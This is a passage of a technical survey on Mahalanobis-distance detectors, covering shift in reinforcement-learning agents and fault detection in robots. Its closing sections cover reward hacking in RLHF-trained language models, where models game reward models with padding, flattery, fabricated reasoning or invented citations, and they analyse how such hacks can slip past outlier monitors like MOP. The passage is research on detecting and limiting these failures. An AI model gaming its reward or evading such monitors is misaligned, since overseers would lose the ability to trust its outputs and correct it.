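These examples are artificial, and good features might prevent such failures in practice. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues tested this on six standard control tasks. They first trained an agent on each task, using deep Q-learning for CartPole and MountainCar and TD3, an actor-critic method, for the simulated robots Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They then used the final policy as the target policy and the last hidden layer of the trained value network as the features. These features should represent the target policy's values well, because the network had learned them for that purpose.

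Each dataset contained one million samples from the target policy. The researchers added either 0.5, 1 or 2 million samples from random behaviour, or one million from one of four weaker policies. They repeated everything five times and measured the error on 100 states. They also tried five strengths of the ridge penalty and reported the best result. Choosing the best requires knowing the true values, so the results would probably be worse in a real application.

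The table shows the root mean squared error of LSTD, the direct method described above, as random data were added. The average true value was 321 for Hopper and 337 for Walker2d.

| Task | Target data only | + 0.5 million random | + 1 million random | + 2 million random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

The error grew almost eightfold on Hopper and fivefold on Walker2d, even though every dataset still contained the original million samples. Fitted Q-iteration also generally got worse as random data were added, with both the pre-trained features and random features.

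Fitted Q-iteration sometimes failed completely on data from weaker policies. In 19 of 24 comparisons, its error was larger than the true difference in value between the target policy and the weaker one, so the estimate couldn't reliably show which policy was better. The error exceeded 1,000 in nine comparisons. HalfCheetah was the exception, with errors of 36 to 86 and true differences of 118 to 483.

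Comparing the target policy's feature covariance with the dataset's would not have detected these failures. If a fraction α of the data comes from the target policy, the data covariance is at least α times the target covariance in every direction, so the ratio of target to data covariance can't exceed 1/α. This limit is 3 for the mixture with the most random data and 2 for the mixtures with weaker policies. In one of the Walker2d mixtures, the ratio was therefore at most 2, but the error was above 1,000.

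The next-state ratio has no such limit. Random behaviour takes a robot into unusual postures, where fitted Q-iteration has to estimate the value of the action the target policy would choose. Neither policy may ever have tried that action in that posture. The additional data therefore introduce state-action pairs whose values can't be determined from the dataset, and bootstrapping spreads the errors in their estimates to other states.

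Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues conclude that offline evaluation is stable only under extremely mild shift. This is a fair description of the two methods they tested, but the datasets contained the information needed for an accurate estimate. Discarding the additional samples would have restored the original accuracy. They also acknowledge that reweighting by the correct probability ratios would have worked, since at least 30% of the trajectories came from the target policy. Real datasets rarely contain such a large share, and the people using them may not know which trajectories came from that policy.

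### Why large shifts did little harm in 2019

Fu and colleagues found that large shifts did little harm, and they observed divergence in only 0.9% of their experiments with function approximation. These findings can be compatible with the 1/γ² condition, because they measured shift between successive training rounds, whereas the condition compares the next states with the data in a single round. A scheme can change its distribution sharply from round to round and still cover the relevant states every time.

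Their setting also removed most of the risk of failure, because the agents had exact targets and a network with two layers of 256 units. A network of that size can represent almost any update in such small problems, so the function class is close to complete. With smaller networks, Fu and colleagues found a considerable gap between the solution fitted Q-iteration reached and the best one the network could represent. They suggest that a network has to represent every intermediate estimate as well as the final one. The features in the 2021 experiments were good enough to represent the final values, but probably not the intermediate ones.

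In the exact setting, broad sampling distributions, such as a uniform one, gave the highest returns. When the agents had to learn from samples, uniform weighting did worse than weighting by the current policy's own visits. On a scale where an expert scores 1, uniform weighting scored 0.19 with a small network and 0.25 with a larger one, compared with 0.45 and 0.39 for the policy's own visits. The advantage of a broad distribution therefore depended partly on having exact targets everywhere.

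When Fu and colleagues trained on a limited number of samples, a replay buffer of data from earlier policies gave a lower error on the current policy's states than fresh data from that policy did. They attribute this mainly to less overfitting. An alarm that led the agent to discard the older data would have made its estimates worse.

So a test that compared successive training batches would have raised many false alarms in these experiments. The next-state ratio can be just as misleading if the function class is complete. Suppose a robot moves in four directions on a large open grid, each state-action pair has its own feature, and the data contain every pair equally often. The target policy chooses only one action in each next state, so the chosen pair appears about four times as often among the next pairs as in the data. At a ratio of 4, the next-state test raises an alarm for any γ of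 0.5 or more, even though fitted Q-iteration converges for every γ below 1.

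## Mahalanobis detectors on deep reinforcement learning agents

The tests so far help an agent decide whether to trust a value estimate. Engineers who have finished training a deep agent often worry instead that a sensor may fail or a motor may jam, and that the agent will carry on as usual. A simple way to detect such faults is to score each new observation by its Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the reference mean, scaled by the centred covariance. This requires no rewards or value function. But without a value estimate that is linear in the features, the distance has no proven link to error, so only experiments can show whether a large distance indicates a problem.

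### Fitting a detector to a trained agent

The engineer first freezes the agent's policy, runs it for many normal episodes and records a vector x at every step. The vector may contain raw observations, such as positions and speeds, or the activations of a layer in the agent's neural network. These records give a mean μ and a centred covariance Σ, and each new vector gets the score

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ).

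Some detectors use the square root, d. When λ is tiny, the average of d² over the reference data equals the number of features, which gives a rough idea of a normal d² score. As in the DSEC oracle, the term λI limits the effect of directions in which the reference data hardly vary.

A few abnormal records in the reference data can hide later faults. Take 99 readings with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and add one faulty reading of 100. The mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 10, so a later reading of 8 has a distance of 0.7 instead of 8. Robust estimators such as the *minimum covariance determinant* prevent this. This method finds the subset of records, of a chosen size, whose covariance has the smallest determinant, and estimates the mean and covariance from that subset. In this example, the subset would exclude the reading of 100.

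Finally, the engineer chooses a threshold. If the features are Gaussian, the engineer can take it from the chi-squared distribution. To avoid assuming the features are Gaussian, the engineer can instead use a high percentile of the scores from additional episodes under normal conditions.

### One Gaussian for each action

A single mean and covariance can describe normal behaviour badly. Suppose one feature is near −5 whenever the robot turns left and near +5 whenever it turns right, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The overall mean is 0 and the overall standard deviation is about 5.1. A value of 0 never occurs in normal operation, but its Mahalanobis distance is 0, the most normal score possible.

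Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by fitting a separate Gaussian for each action, using the states in which the agent chooses it. In the example, the value of 0 is then five standard deviations from both means. Their detector, MDX, is designed to detect random disturbances, states unlike those in training, and adversarial changes, which an attacker designs to mislead the agent.

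One version of MDX uses robust estimates. Another drops the Gaussian assumption and uses *conformal inference*, which evaluates a new score by its rank among the scores of held-out normal data. Zhang and colleagues report that MDX was effective on classical control tasks, Atari games and driving scenarios.

### Switching to a slower controller

An alarm is more useful if the system has a safe fallback. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) proposes one for a simulated particle accelerator. Normally, a trained agent sets the strengths of 22 magnets that keep the beam narrow. When the Mahalanobis distance is high, *extremum seeking* takes over. This method makes small changes to the settings and keeps adjusting them in the direction that improves the measured beam quality. It can adapt when the accelerator changes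 because it doesn't use a model of the accelerator. With 22 magnets, however, it can be slow and may settle on a mediocre solution, so it starts from the agent's recommended settings.

The detector's input is a beam profile of 16,000 numbers (four curves at 4,000 points each), whose covariance matrix would have 256 million entries. Saxena and Scheinker therefore train a *variational autoencoder* on 680,000 simulated profiles. This network compresses each profile to three numbers and reconstructs the profile from them. Training also pushes the three numbers towards a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and covariance I, so d² is the sum of their squares. A version with two numbers reconstructed the profiles less accurately, and its numbers were far from Gaussian.

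To test the detector, the researchers gradually moved one magnet by a metre, which never happened during the agent's training. The beam became uneven and was at risk of hitting the pipe wall. Most normal profiles had Mahalanobis distances of roughly 2 to 4, and the distance rose to about 5 or 6 as the magnet moved.

The false alarm rate depends heavily on whether these values are squared. In a three-dimensional standard Gaussian, d² exceeds 5 about 17% of the time, so a threshold of 5 on d² would take control away from the agent for about one normal profile in six. The unsquared distance d exceeds 5 only about once in 65,000 profiles. Saxena and Scheinker define their score as d² but don't give a threshold, and they leave a test of the complete system to future work.

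Another weakness is that the reference data differs from the agent's training data. The autoencoder's profiles come from random changes to an expert's magnet settings, while the agent trained on beams with varied starting conditions. A profile can therefore resemble the reference data without resembling anything the agent encountered in training.

*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Moletta, Welle and colleagues, 2025) measured the Mahalanobis distance on a real robot arm that scoops rice from one bowl into another. The arm learned by imitating people, not from rewards, but the detector works the same way. A neural network encodes the camera images and the arm's position as 1,056 numbers, so a normal distance is about √1,056, or 32.

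In the trial that Moletta and colleagues examined most closely, the weakest policy's distance peaked at about 160, when the spoon missed the target bowl and the robot got stuck. The distances for two better policies started at around 40 and stayed far below that peak throughout. The distance was less useful for comparing these two policies, because their distances were similar even though one moved 49 grams of rice on average and the other 41. Their distances also jumped near the end, probably because the robot stopped abruptly and shook the camera. Moletta and colleagues conclude that the distance identifies failures better than it predicts performance. In their system, a person still decides when to take control.

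### Nine kinds of anomaly

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (July 2026) compared the Mahalanobis distance with seven other detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark that uses LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight observation variables and four engine commands. They fitted the detectors on 30 normal episodes of a trained agent, each up to 500 steps long. They then ran the agent for 20 episodes with each of nine anomalies, which began a third of the way through the episode.

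Five of the anomalies alter the recorded observations after the episode has finished:

- *State noise* adds random errors to all readings.
- *Feature dropout* sets readings to zero at random.
- A *regime switch* shifts all readings and increases their spread.
- A *correlation break* shuffles some of the readings across time steps.
- *Observation delay* replaces each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier.

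The other four change the simulation while the agent is flying:

- A *stuck actuator* repeats an old engine command instead of carrying out the new one.
- *Dynamics scaling* makes every movement larger by a constant factor.
- *Gradual drift* increases that factor slowly.
- *Action-conditioned dynamics* changes the movement only after one particular command.

The main measure is the *AUROC*, the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous step a higher score than a random normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

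### Scores that drift in normal episodes

An AUROC that compares scores after a fault begins with scores before it also reflects how scores change over a normal episode. A lander starts high above the ground and ends up standing on it, so its early and late scores differ even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose normal scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and average 1 in the first third of an episode and 2 afterwards. A random late score is then higher than a random early one 76% of the time, so the detector would have an AUROC of 0.76 without any fault.

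Mittag and colleagues therefore use *matched-time evaluation*. They pair each faulty episode with a normal one that has the same random seed and compare the two episodes' scores at the same step, so drift common to both no longer counts as detection.

With this correction, the average AUROC of a detector that measures Lyapunov divergence (how quickly similar trajectories move apart) fell from 0.90 to 0.54, so it had mostly been detecting the passage of time. The best detector, PEDM, fell from 0.94 to 0.87. PEDM uses a group of neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and its score is the smallest error among several sampled predictions.

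As a further check, they labelled the later part of normal episodes as faulty. On these labels, the Lyapunov detector had an AUROC of 0.81 and the Mahalanobis detector had 0.66.

In November, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) repeated the check with fifteen detectors in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. Eight responded significantly to imaginary faults, including the Mahalanobis detector, PEDM and the paper's new method, ACTI. In an early trial with a single agent and no matching, giving a detector access to the agent's actions seemed to raise its AUROC by 0.09. With matching and ten agents per environment, the gain was only 0.01.

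Matched-time evaluation isn't possible in real use, because a robot with a jammed motor has no healthy copy running alongside it for comparison. A detector can instead learn the mean and standard deviation of its score at each step of a normal episode, and use them to measure how far a new score is from that step's mean. Compared with a single calibration for all steps, this raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.009 and triggered the alarm 16 steps earlier. The method suits tasks whose episodes follow a similar timetable. If a delivery robot sometimes waits a minute for a lift, it may be at a different stage of each trip at step 300.

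### Results by anomaly and environment

In the July benchmark, the Mahalanobis detector had an average matched-time AUROC of 0.649, the sixth best of eight. It scored 0.981 on the regime switch, which moves readings away from the reference mean, and 0.889 on the stuck actuator. It averaged about 0.57 on the other seven anomalies.

The November study covers six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. They include Acrobot, a two-link pendulum; HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, which are simulated walking robots; and Breakout, a small video game. Before running any detectors, Mittag and colleagues checked that each anomaly had at least five distinct levels of effect and that its effect didn't fall as its severity rose. Of the 54 combinations of anomaly and environment, 39 passed these and other checks. Only state noise, feature dropout, the regime switch and the stuck actuator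 passed in all six environments.

The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector first and that of PEDM second. The top row averages over the four anomalies that passed the checks everywhere, and a dash marks a combination that failed them.

| Anomaly | LunarLander | Acrobot | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four common anomalies | 0.753 / 0.885 | 0.645 / 0.904 | 0.890 / 0.969 | 0.916 / 0.961 | 0.959 / 0.981 | 0.797 / 0.805 |
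| Correlation break | 0.600 / 0.932 | – | 0.816 / 0.943 | 0.788 / 0.880 | 0.906 / 0.957 | 0.898 / 0.881 |
| Dynamics scaling | 0.545 / 0.790 | 0.537 / 0.948 | – | – | – | 0.835 / 0.727 |
| Gradual drift | 0.533 / 0.729 | 0.522 / 0.894 | – | – | – | 0.769 / 0.667 |
| Observation delay | 0.504 / 0.733 | – | – | – | – | 0.482 / 0.540 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | – | 0.501 / 0.622 | – | – | – | 0.419 / 0.600 |

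On the four common anomalies, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.827 across the environments and ranked twelfth of fifteen. It did well on the walking robots and badly on Acrobot.

The shape of the normal data may explain part of the Acrobot result. Acrobot's observations include the sine and cosine of each link's angle. If a link swings all the way round, these two numbers trace a circle with the mean at its centre, and every normal point has d² = 2. If a broken sensor makes both readings zero, the point lands on the mean and d² falls to 0, which is lower than the score from any working sensor.

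The Mahalanobis detector beat PEDM in three cases, all in Breakout, where the detectors receive a compressed version of the game's screen instead of positions and speeds. Exaggerating the changes between screens may create pictures that the real game could never show, which would make even single observations look odd.

Neither study tested MDX. Their Mahalanobis detector fits one Gaussian to all the observations, without grouping them by action or using network features, so its weak results may not apply to MDX.

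### Faults that leave single states looking normal

PEDM's advantage in most of the table comes from scoring *transitions* (a state, an action and the next state) instead of single states. Suppose a robot drives up and down a ten-metre corridor and spends equal time at every position. Its mean position is 5 metres, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 metres. Each "forward" command normally moves it one metre, give or take 0.1. Then the motor jams at 4 metres, and the robot stays there when it receives the next "forward" command.

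A position of 4 metres is ordinary, about 0.3 standard deviations from the mean. The transition is unusual because the robot should have reached 5 metres. The prediction error is ten times its usual size, so a detector that checks transitions can raise an alarm after one step.

A detector of single states may eventually catch the fault, because the agent keeps reacting to its effects. A lander that repeats the wrong engine command soon tilts or drifts into positions it never reaches in normal flight. In the July benchmark, the best detector for the stuck actuator was one that estimates how common each state is, with an AUROC of 0.919. The Mahalanobis detector wasn't far behind, and it raised its first alarm an average of 32 steps after the fault began. Mittag and colleagues point out that such detectors identify the consequences of the fault rather than the fault itself.

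Delayed observations are harder to detect. Each one is a real observation from a few steps earlier, so the distribution of single states hardly changes, and the Mahalanobis detector does no better than chance. The change from one delayed observation to the next also looks normal, and only the match between actions and movements is wrong. This is clear from the November results for LunarLander, where a transition detector without access to the actions had an AUROC of 0.517 on this anomaly, compared with 0.733 for PEDM.

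The detector that the November study recommends, ACTI-Forward, also uses a Mahalanobis distance, but applies it to prediction errors. A neural network predicts how the state will change, and the detector treats its error e as Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ_e. The negative log-likelihood of the error is then

½ eᵀ Σ_e⁻¹ e + a constant,

which is half the squared Mahalanobis distance of e from zero, apart from the constant. The detector compares this number with its usual value at that step and averages the result over the last 20 steps. Its AUROC on the four common anomalies is about 0.96.

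The full ACTI method adds a second network that predicts the previous state from the next one, an idea from the physics of irreversible processes. ACTI had the highest AUROC of the fifteen detectors in the main comparison, 0.958, but the second network didn't help. The forward-only version's AUROC was not significantly different, and it raised alarms about two steps earlier.

Part of this success comes from averaging over time, which the standard Mahalanobis detector doesn't do. At a middle level of severity, averaging over 20 steps raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969. A Mahalanobis detector applied to the state and action together, with the same averaging and step-by-step calibration, is a fairer comparison. It scored 0.862, so most of the gap to ACTI-Forward remains.

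The plain Mahalanobis detector still needs very little compute. Fitting it took about 3 milliseconds, compared with 44 seconds for PEDM, and it scored each transition about 6,000 times faster. ACTI was roughly 50 times slower than the Mahalanobis detector, but it took under 2 microseconds per transition, which is fast enough for most robots.

### Thresholds when successive steps are alike

A detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. In the November study, the threshold for most detectors was the 95th percentile of the scores from 20 normal episodes. As intended, the Mahalanobis detector raised alarms on about 5% of normal steps, or about 25 false alarms in a 500-step episode.

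If the steps were independent, almost every normal episode would contain a false alarm, because the chance of avoiding one for 500 steps would be 0.95⁵⁰⁰, less than one in 100 billion. Real scores change slowly, so false alarms tend to come in clusters, and some episodes may have none.

Correlation also makes the threshold unreliable. Twenty episodes of 500 steps give 10,000 scores, but a single episode that is unusual from the start can contribute 500 high scores, or 5% of the total. The 95th percentile can then depend on whether the calibration data include such an episode.

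The error is worse for detectors that average scores over time and use a threshold derived for independent steps. Suppose each normal score has a correlation of 0.9 with the next one, and the correlation decays geometrically with the number of steps between scores. Averaging 20 scores then reduces the standard deviation to 74% of its original value, compared with 22% if the steps were independent. With Gaussian scores, a threshold that should give false alarms on 5% of steps gives them on about 31%.

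One solution is to count episodes instead of steps. The engineer records the highest score in each of 20 normal episodes and sets the threshold at the highest of these 20 scores. If the next normal episode comes from the same distribution and is independent of the others, the probability that its highest score exceeds the threshold is at most 1/21, or about 5%. To guarantee 1%, the engineer needs 99 episodes. The same reasoning applies to conformal inference, whose guarantee requires the new score and the calibration scores to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive steps of one episode don't satisfy this condition.

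Such high thresholds can delay real alarms. In the July benchmark, PEDM's threshold was the highest score on a set of normal transitions. PEDM had the best AUROC but took an average of 272 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise an alarm. In the November study, with the 95th percentile as its threshold, it took 12.5 steps. The two studies average over different anomalies, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference.

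The short delays in November are less impressive than they seem, because the first alarm after the fault counts as a detection even if the fault didn't cause it. Random alarms on 5% of steps would give an average delay of about 19 steps, while the best detectors took 11 to 13. The Mahalanobis detector took 53, and a likely reason is that its false alarms cluster. When false alarms come in long runs, the gaps between runs are also long, so the detector gets fewer lucky detections than it would if the alarms were spread evenly.

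### A fixed policy in a changed environment

Both benchmarks count every step after the start of an anomaly as one that a detector should flag, whether or not the anomaly does any harm. Three of the four common anomalies can't have done any, because the software altered the records after the episode was over. The agent never received the corrupted readings, and its return didn't change. A real sensor fault would usually reach the agent and alter its actions. The AUROC therefore measures how well a detector detects change, but provides little information about false alarms and misses when these are defined by whether the value estimate is inaccurate.

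The benchmarks also keep each agent's policy fixed and change its environment or its records, so they test environment-caused shifts and not the policy-caused shifts that the DSEC oracle is meant for. Wibowo and colleagues warn that an agent that performs well under one kind of shift isn't necessarily robust to another. They were writing about agents, but the warning applies to detectors as well.

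The ranking of the detectors might even be reversed. Suppose the delivery robot has always turned left and now starts turning right. Its motors respond as before, so an accurate model of its movements predicts every step correctly and raises no alarm, even though the robot has learned almost nothing about the value of the right corridor. A detector of single states could flag the new corridor immediately. Mittag and colleagues acknowledge this gap in transition models and included a detector of unfamiliar states and actions to address it. Adding its score to ACTI's brought no benefit in their tests, but none of the tests involved a new policy.

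The rice-scooping robot comes closer to this case. Its surroundings hadn't changed, but its own mistakes took it into situations the demonstrations didn't cover. The Mahalanobis distance rose clearly when the robot got stuck there, although the detailed evidence comes from a single trial.

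## Reward models for language models: counting outlier responses

Engineers use the Mahalanobis distance to detect faults around control agents whose policies stay fixed. Researchers have also used it with language models to detect a shift caused by the policy itself, in which the model learns to write responses that its reward model can't judge reliably.

### How high scores stop meaning good answers

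Developers often train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They first teach a language model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The SFT model then writes two responses to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one. Developers fit a *reward model* to these choices. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that outputs a single score. In the standard *Bradley–Terry model*, the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

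1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores, so a lead of two points means a probability of 88%. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to write responses with higher scores. A penalty of strength β usually discourages it from moving far from the SFT model's word probabilities.

Here the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, so the reward model's training involves no bootstrapping. The prompts and people's preferences stay the same, but the language model starts to write responses unlike the ones people compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even with unlimited comparisons, the reward model that best fits the SFT responses is generally not the best one for a later policy. A reward model usually can't represent human preferences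 exactly, so its best fit depends on which responses it learns from.

Scores can then keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists padding, flattery and fabricated reasoning among the typical forms.

Optimisation can turn a rare error into a common one. The policy with the best balance of score and penalty multiplies each response's SFT probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Suppose ordinary responses have a score and a true reward of 0, but one response in 10,000 has a score of 1 and a true reward of −1. The reward model's mean squared error on SFT responses is only 0.0004, but the bad response makes up 1.5% of the new policy's output when β = 0.2 and 69% when β = 0.1. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues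 (2026) therefore judge a reward model by the true reward of the resulting policy rather than by its error on SFT responses.

### From distances to a share of outliers

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes the *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability* (MOP) as a warning signal for this drift. MOP is the share of a model's responses that lie unusually far from the SFT model's responses.

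The features come from InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers, called *latent features*, and computes the score from them with a small neural network. During training, a penalty limits how much information the features carry about the response. This *information bottleneck* pushes the model to keep what helps predict people's choices and drop the rest. The penalty also pulls the features towards a standard Gaussian distribution.

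The calculation has four steps:

- Collect responses from the SFT model and fit a mean μ and a centred covariance Σ to their latent features.
- For each response from the model in training, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance d² of its latent features from μ, scaled by Σ.
- Convert d² to a p-value, the probability that a normal response would be at least as far away. If the SFT features are Gaussian, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature.
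- Flag the response if its p-value is below 0.01. MOP is the flagged share.

With two features, the p-value is e^(−d²/2), so the threshold on d² is −2 ln 0.01 = 9.21. Suppose the SFT features have mean (0, 0), standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and no correlation. A response at (4, 0) has d² = 4 and a p-value of 0.14, so it passes. A response at (0, 2) has d² = 16 and a p-value of 0.0003, so the test flags it, even though its ordinary distance from the mean is smaller.

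Among 10,000 normal responses with Gaussian features, the test flags 100 on average and usually between 80 and 120. A count of 110 is therefore unremarkable, but 1,000 would be clear evidence of a shift. With 128 features, the average normal d² is 128 and the threshold is about 168.

### Tests on four models and fifteen datasets

Miao and colleagues trained four language models: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used fifteen datasets of questions, instructions and safety-related prompts to compare each model's responses before and after reinforcement learning.

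GPT-4 was given each prompt and response and told to label the response as hacked if it repeated itself severely, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. On all four models and all fifteen datasets, the hacked responses were clear outliers in InfoRM's latent features, while the other responses stayed close to the SFT model's.

When the researchers trained a policy against a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. They also used MOP to decide when to stop training. On two datasets with Llama2-7B, early stopping greatly improved the policy and worked better than the usual penalty on word probabilities. This is good evidence that the signal is useful, because the policy's reward came from the standard reward model, and InfoRM's distances were used only to decide when to stop training.

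The evidence about individual responses is less complete, because Miao and colleagues show the match between outliers and hacked responses in plots but don't report how many flags were false or how many hacks the test missed. The three criteria also describe obvious failures. A well-written answer with an invented fact meets none of them, so testing against these labels can't show whether MOP detects such answers.

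The choice of features seems to be crucial. Outliers in a standard reward model were scattered and didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses, so Miao and colleagues use MOP only with InfoRM. However, their evidence for this difference comes from a two-dimensional t-SNE map, which preserves neighbourhoods but can distort larger distances. Detection rates in the original features would be stronger evidence.

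### The real false-alarm rate

The nominal false-alarm rate of 1% depends on the Gaussian assumption. Suppose there are two features, and 90% of normal responses are ordinary prose, with a variance of 1 in each feature. The other 10% are poems and code, with the same mean but a variance of 9. The overall variance is 1.8, so the test flags responses whose squared Euclidean distance from the mean exceeds 1.8 × 9.21 = 16.6. It flags 40% of the poems and code and almost none of the prose, so MOP is about 4% before any hacking occurs.

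Miao and colleagues make the data more nearly Gaussian by keeping only samples inside a high-probability ellipsoid, but trimming the SFT responses this way also shrinks the covariance. If the data were exactly Gaussian with two features, discarding the most distant 5% before fitting the covariance would double the false-alarm rate to about 2%. The researchers also apply a mapping that preserves local differences between features, and the chi-squared formula may not hold afterward.

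Fitting the covariance to too few SFT responses also makes the test flag too many normal responses. With 128 Gaussian features, the test would flag about 14% of new normal responses if the covariance were fitted to 1,000 responses, and about 1.4% if it were fitted to 10,000.

As with control agents, developers can avoid the chi-squared formula by taking the threshold from additional normal data, for example the 100th largest distance among 10,000 new SFT responses. This works better for language models than for robots, because responses to separately drawn prompts are independent, unlike successive steps of an episode. Even without this correction, a sudden rise in MOP, such as from 4% to 40%, indicates a shift.

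### Good outliers and hidden hacks

A more basic problem is that MOP compares responses with those of an earlier model, so it can also flag improvements. Any improvement that raises the reward model's score must also change the features. If the score is linear in the features, a response that scores k standard deviations above the SFT average has a Mahalanobis distance of at least k. With two features, the test therefore flags every response that scores more than 3.03 standard deviations above that average, whether the score reflects real quality or reward hacking.

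If the SFT model's scores are Gaussian, the best of 1,000 attempts scores about 3.24 standard deviations above average. A policy that always matched that score would trigger the alarm on most of its responses. This rule is only approximate for InfoRM, because its scores aren't exactly linear in its features.

With 128 features, improvements can raise a linear score further without being flagged, because the score guarantees a flag only when it is more than 13 standard deviations from its mean. But hacks can also go further without being flagged. If a response is typical in 127 directions, those directions contribute about 127 to d², so the test flags the response only if it is at least about 6.4 standard deviations from the mean in the remaining direction. With a single feature, 2.6 would be enough.

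Some hacks may not change the features at all. If people failed to notice invented citations when they compared responses, a bottleneck that keeps only the information that predicts their choices is unlikely to distinguish real citations from invented ones. Wang and colleagues give the similar example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score. No threshold on the distance can detect a hack that leaves the features unchanged, just as none could detect that the robot had taken the lift to an empty corridor with familiar features.

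Detectors trained on labelled hacks do not rely on the assumption that unusual responses are bad. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tunes one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trains a classifier on their internal activations. Such a classifier can ignore harmless novelty, but it may not detect kinds of hack missing from its examples. *RH-Detect* (2026) therefore tests trained detectors on data sources not used in their training.

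### Penalising distance during training

Miao and colleagues also use the Mahalanobis distance in the reward, subtracting γ times the distance from InfoRM's score, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the usual penalty on word probabilities, this penalty lets the model change its wording freely as long as the latent features stay similar.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the responses of Llama2-7B trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty. In each pair, the first number is the percentage of wins and the second is the percentage of losses. The remaining comparisons were ties.

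| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM, no penalty | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 |
| InfoRM, word-probability penalty | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Standard reward model, word-probability penalty | 66.3 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 16.1 |

On helpfulness prompts, most of the gain came from InfoRM, and the distance penalty added little. The penalty helped more on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still produced some hacked responses. Policies trained with the penalty also had low MOP, but this is weak evidence of success because the penalty directly reduces the distances used to compute MOP. The win rates are better evidence, although GPT-4 may also miss some flaws.

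Miao and colleagues also offer a proof that the distance penalty is equivalent to *pessimistic* reinforcement learning, which scores each policy by the worst reward function consistent with the data. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in the features and that the responses in the human comparisons come from the SFT model. The second assumption doesn't hold in their main experiments, where the SFT model was trained on ShareGPT conversations and the reward model on Anthropic's comparisons, whose responses came from other models. The distance therefore measures how far a response is from the SFT model's output, not from the reward model's training data.

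The proof also takes the worst reward function separately for each response, as if this were the same as taking one worst function for the whole policy. These two approaches can give very different penalties.

### A penalty based on the comparison data

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, had already built a penalty on the reward model's own training data. They describe each response by the last-layer features e of an ordinary reward model and sum eeᵀ over all the responses that people compared, plus a regulariser, to get a matrix M. The uncertainty of a new score is then

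b√(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where b depends on the data and the required confidence. Apart from b, this is the square root of the elliptical score, which exploring agents use as a bonus. The error bound behind it assumes an infinitely wide network and includes an additional constant.

The simplest penalty subtracts this uncertainty from each score. Zhang and colleagues instead look for the single set of reward weights, within the ellipse of plausible weights, that gives the policy the lowest average reward. They also measure reward relative to that of acceptable reference answers, so the penalty becomes b√(gᵀM⁻¹g), where g is the average features of the policy's responses minus those of the reference answers.

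Suppose M = diag(100, 1), b = 1, and the policy writes responses with features (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally often. Each response has an uncertainty of about 1, so penalising them separately gives an average penalty of about 1. But an error in the second weight overrates one response and underrates the other by the same amount, so it cancels in the average. The average features are (1, 0), and without reference answers the penalty for the whole policy is only 0.1. If the policy shifts towards the higher-scoring response, the average features move away from (1, 0) and the penalty grows.

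To check the uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the "true" rewards. On both a dialogue dataset and a set of Reddit summaries, the uncertainty rose as the gap between the ordinary score and the true reward grew. An ensemble of three smaller reward models tracked this gap less reliably on the summaries.

This result may be consistent with the failure that Miao and colleagues saw in a standard reward model. The uncertainty can track the average error over many responses during training and still be too noisy to identify individual hacks. The two methods also use different reference data.

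Later tests used reward models trained on human preferences, and the researchers compared responses using GPT-4 and human labels. The full method beat ordinary training on 75% of summaries and lost on 18%. In dialogue, it won 31% of comparisons and lost 20%. Part of the gain came from the reference answers. The method won on 55% of summaries and lost on 39% against training that used the same reference answers but no pessimism.

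The uncertainty computed from the matrix M can also be too low, because human comparisons provide information only about features that differ between the two responses. Suppose half of the prompts are in French, and both responses always use the language of the prompt. The feature "written in French" then counts as well covered in M, although the comparisons don't determine its weight at all. If the policy started answering English prompts in French, the score could be badly wrong while the uncertainty stayed low.

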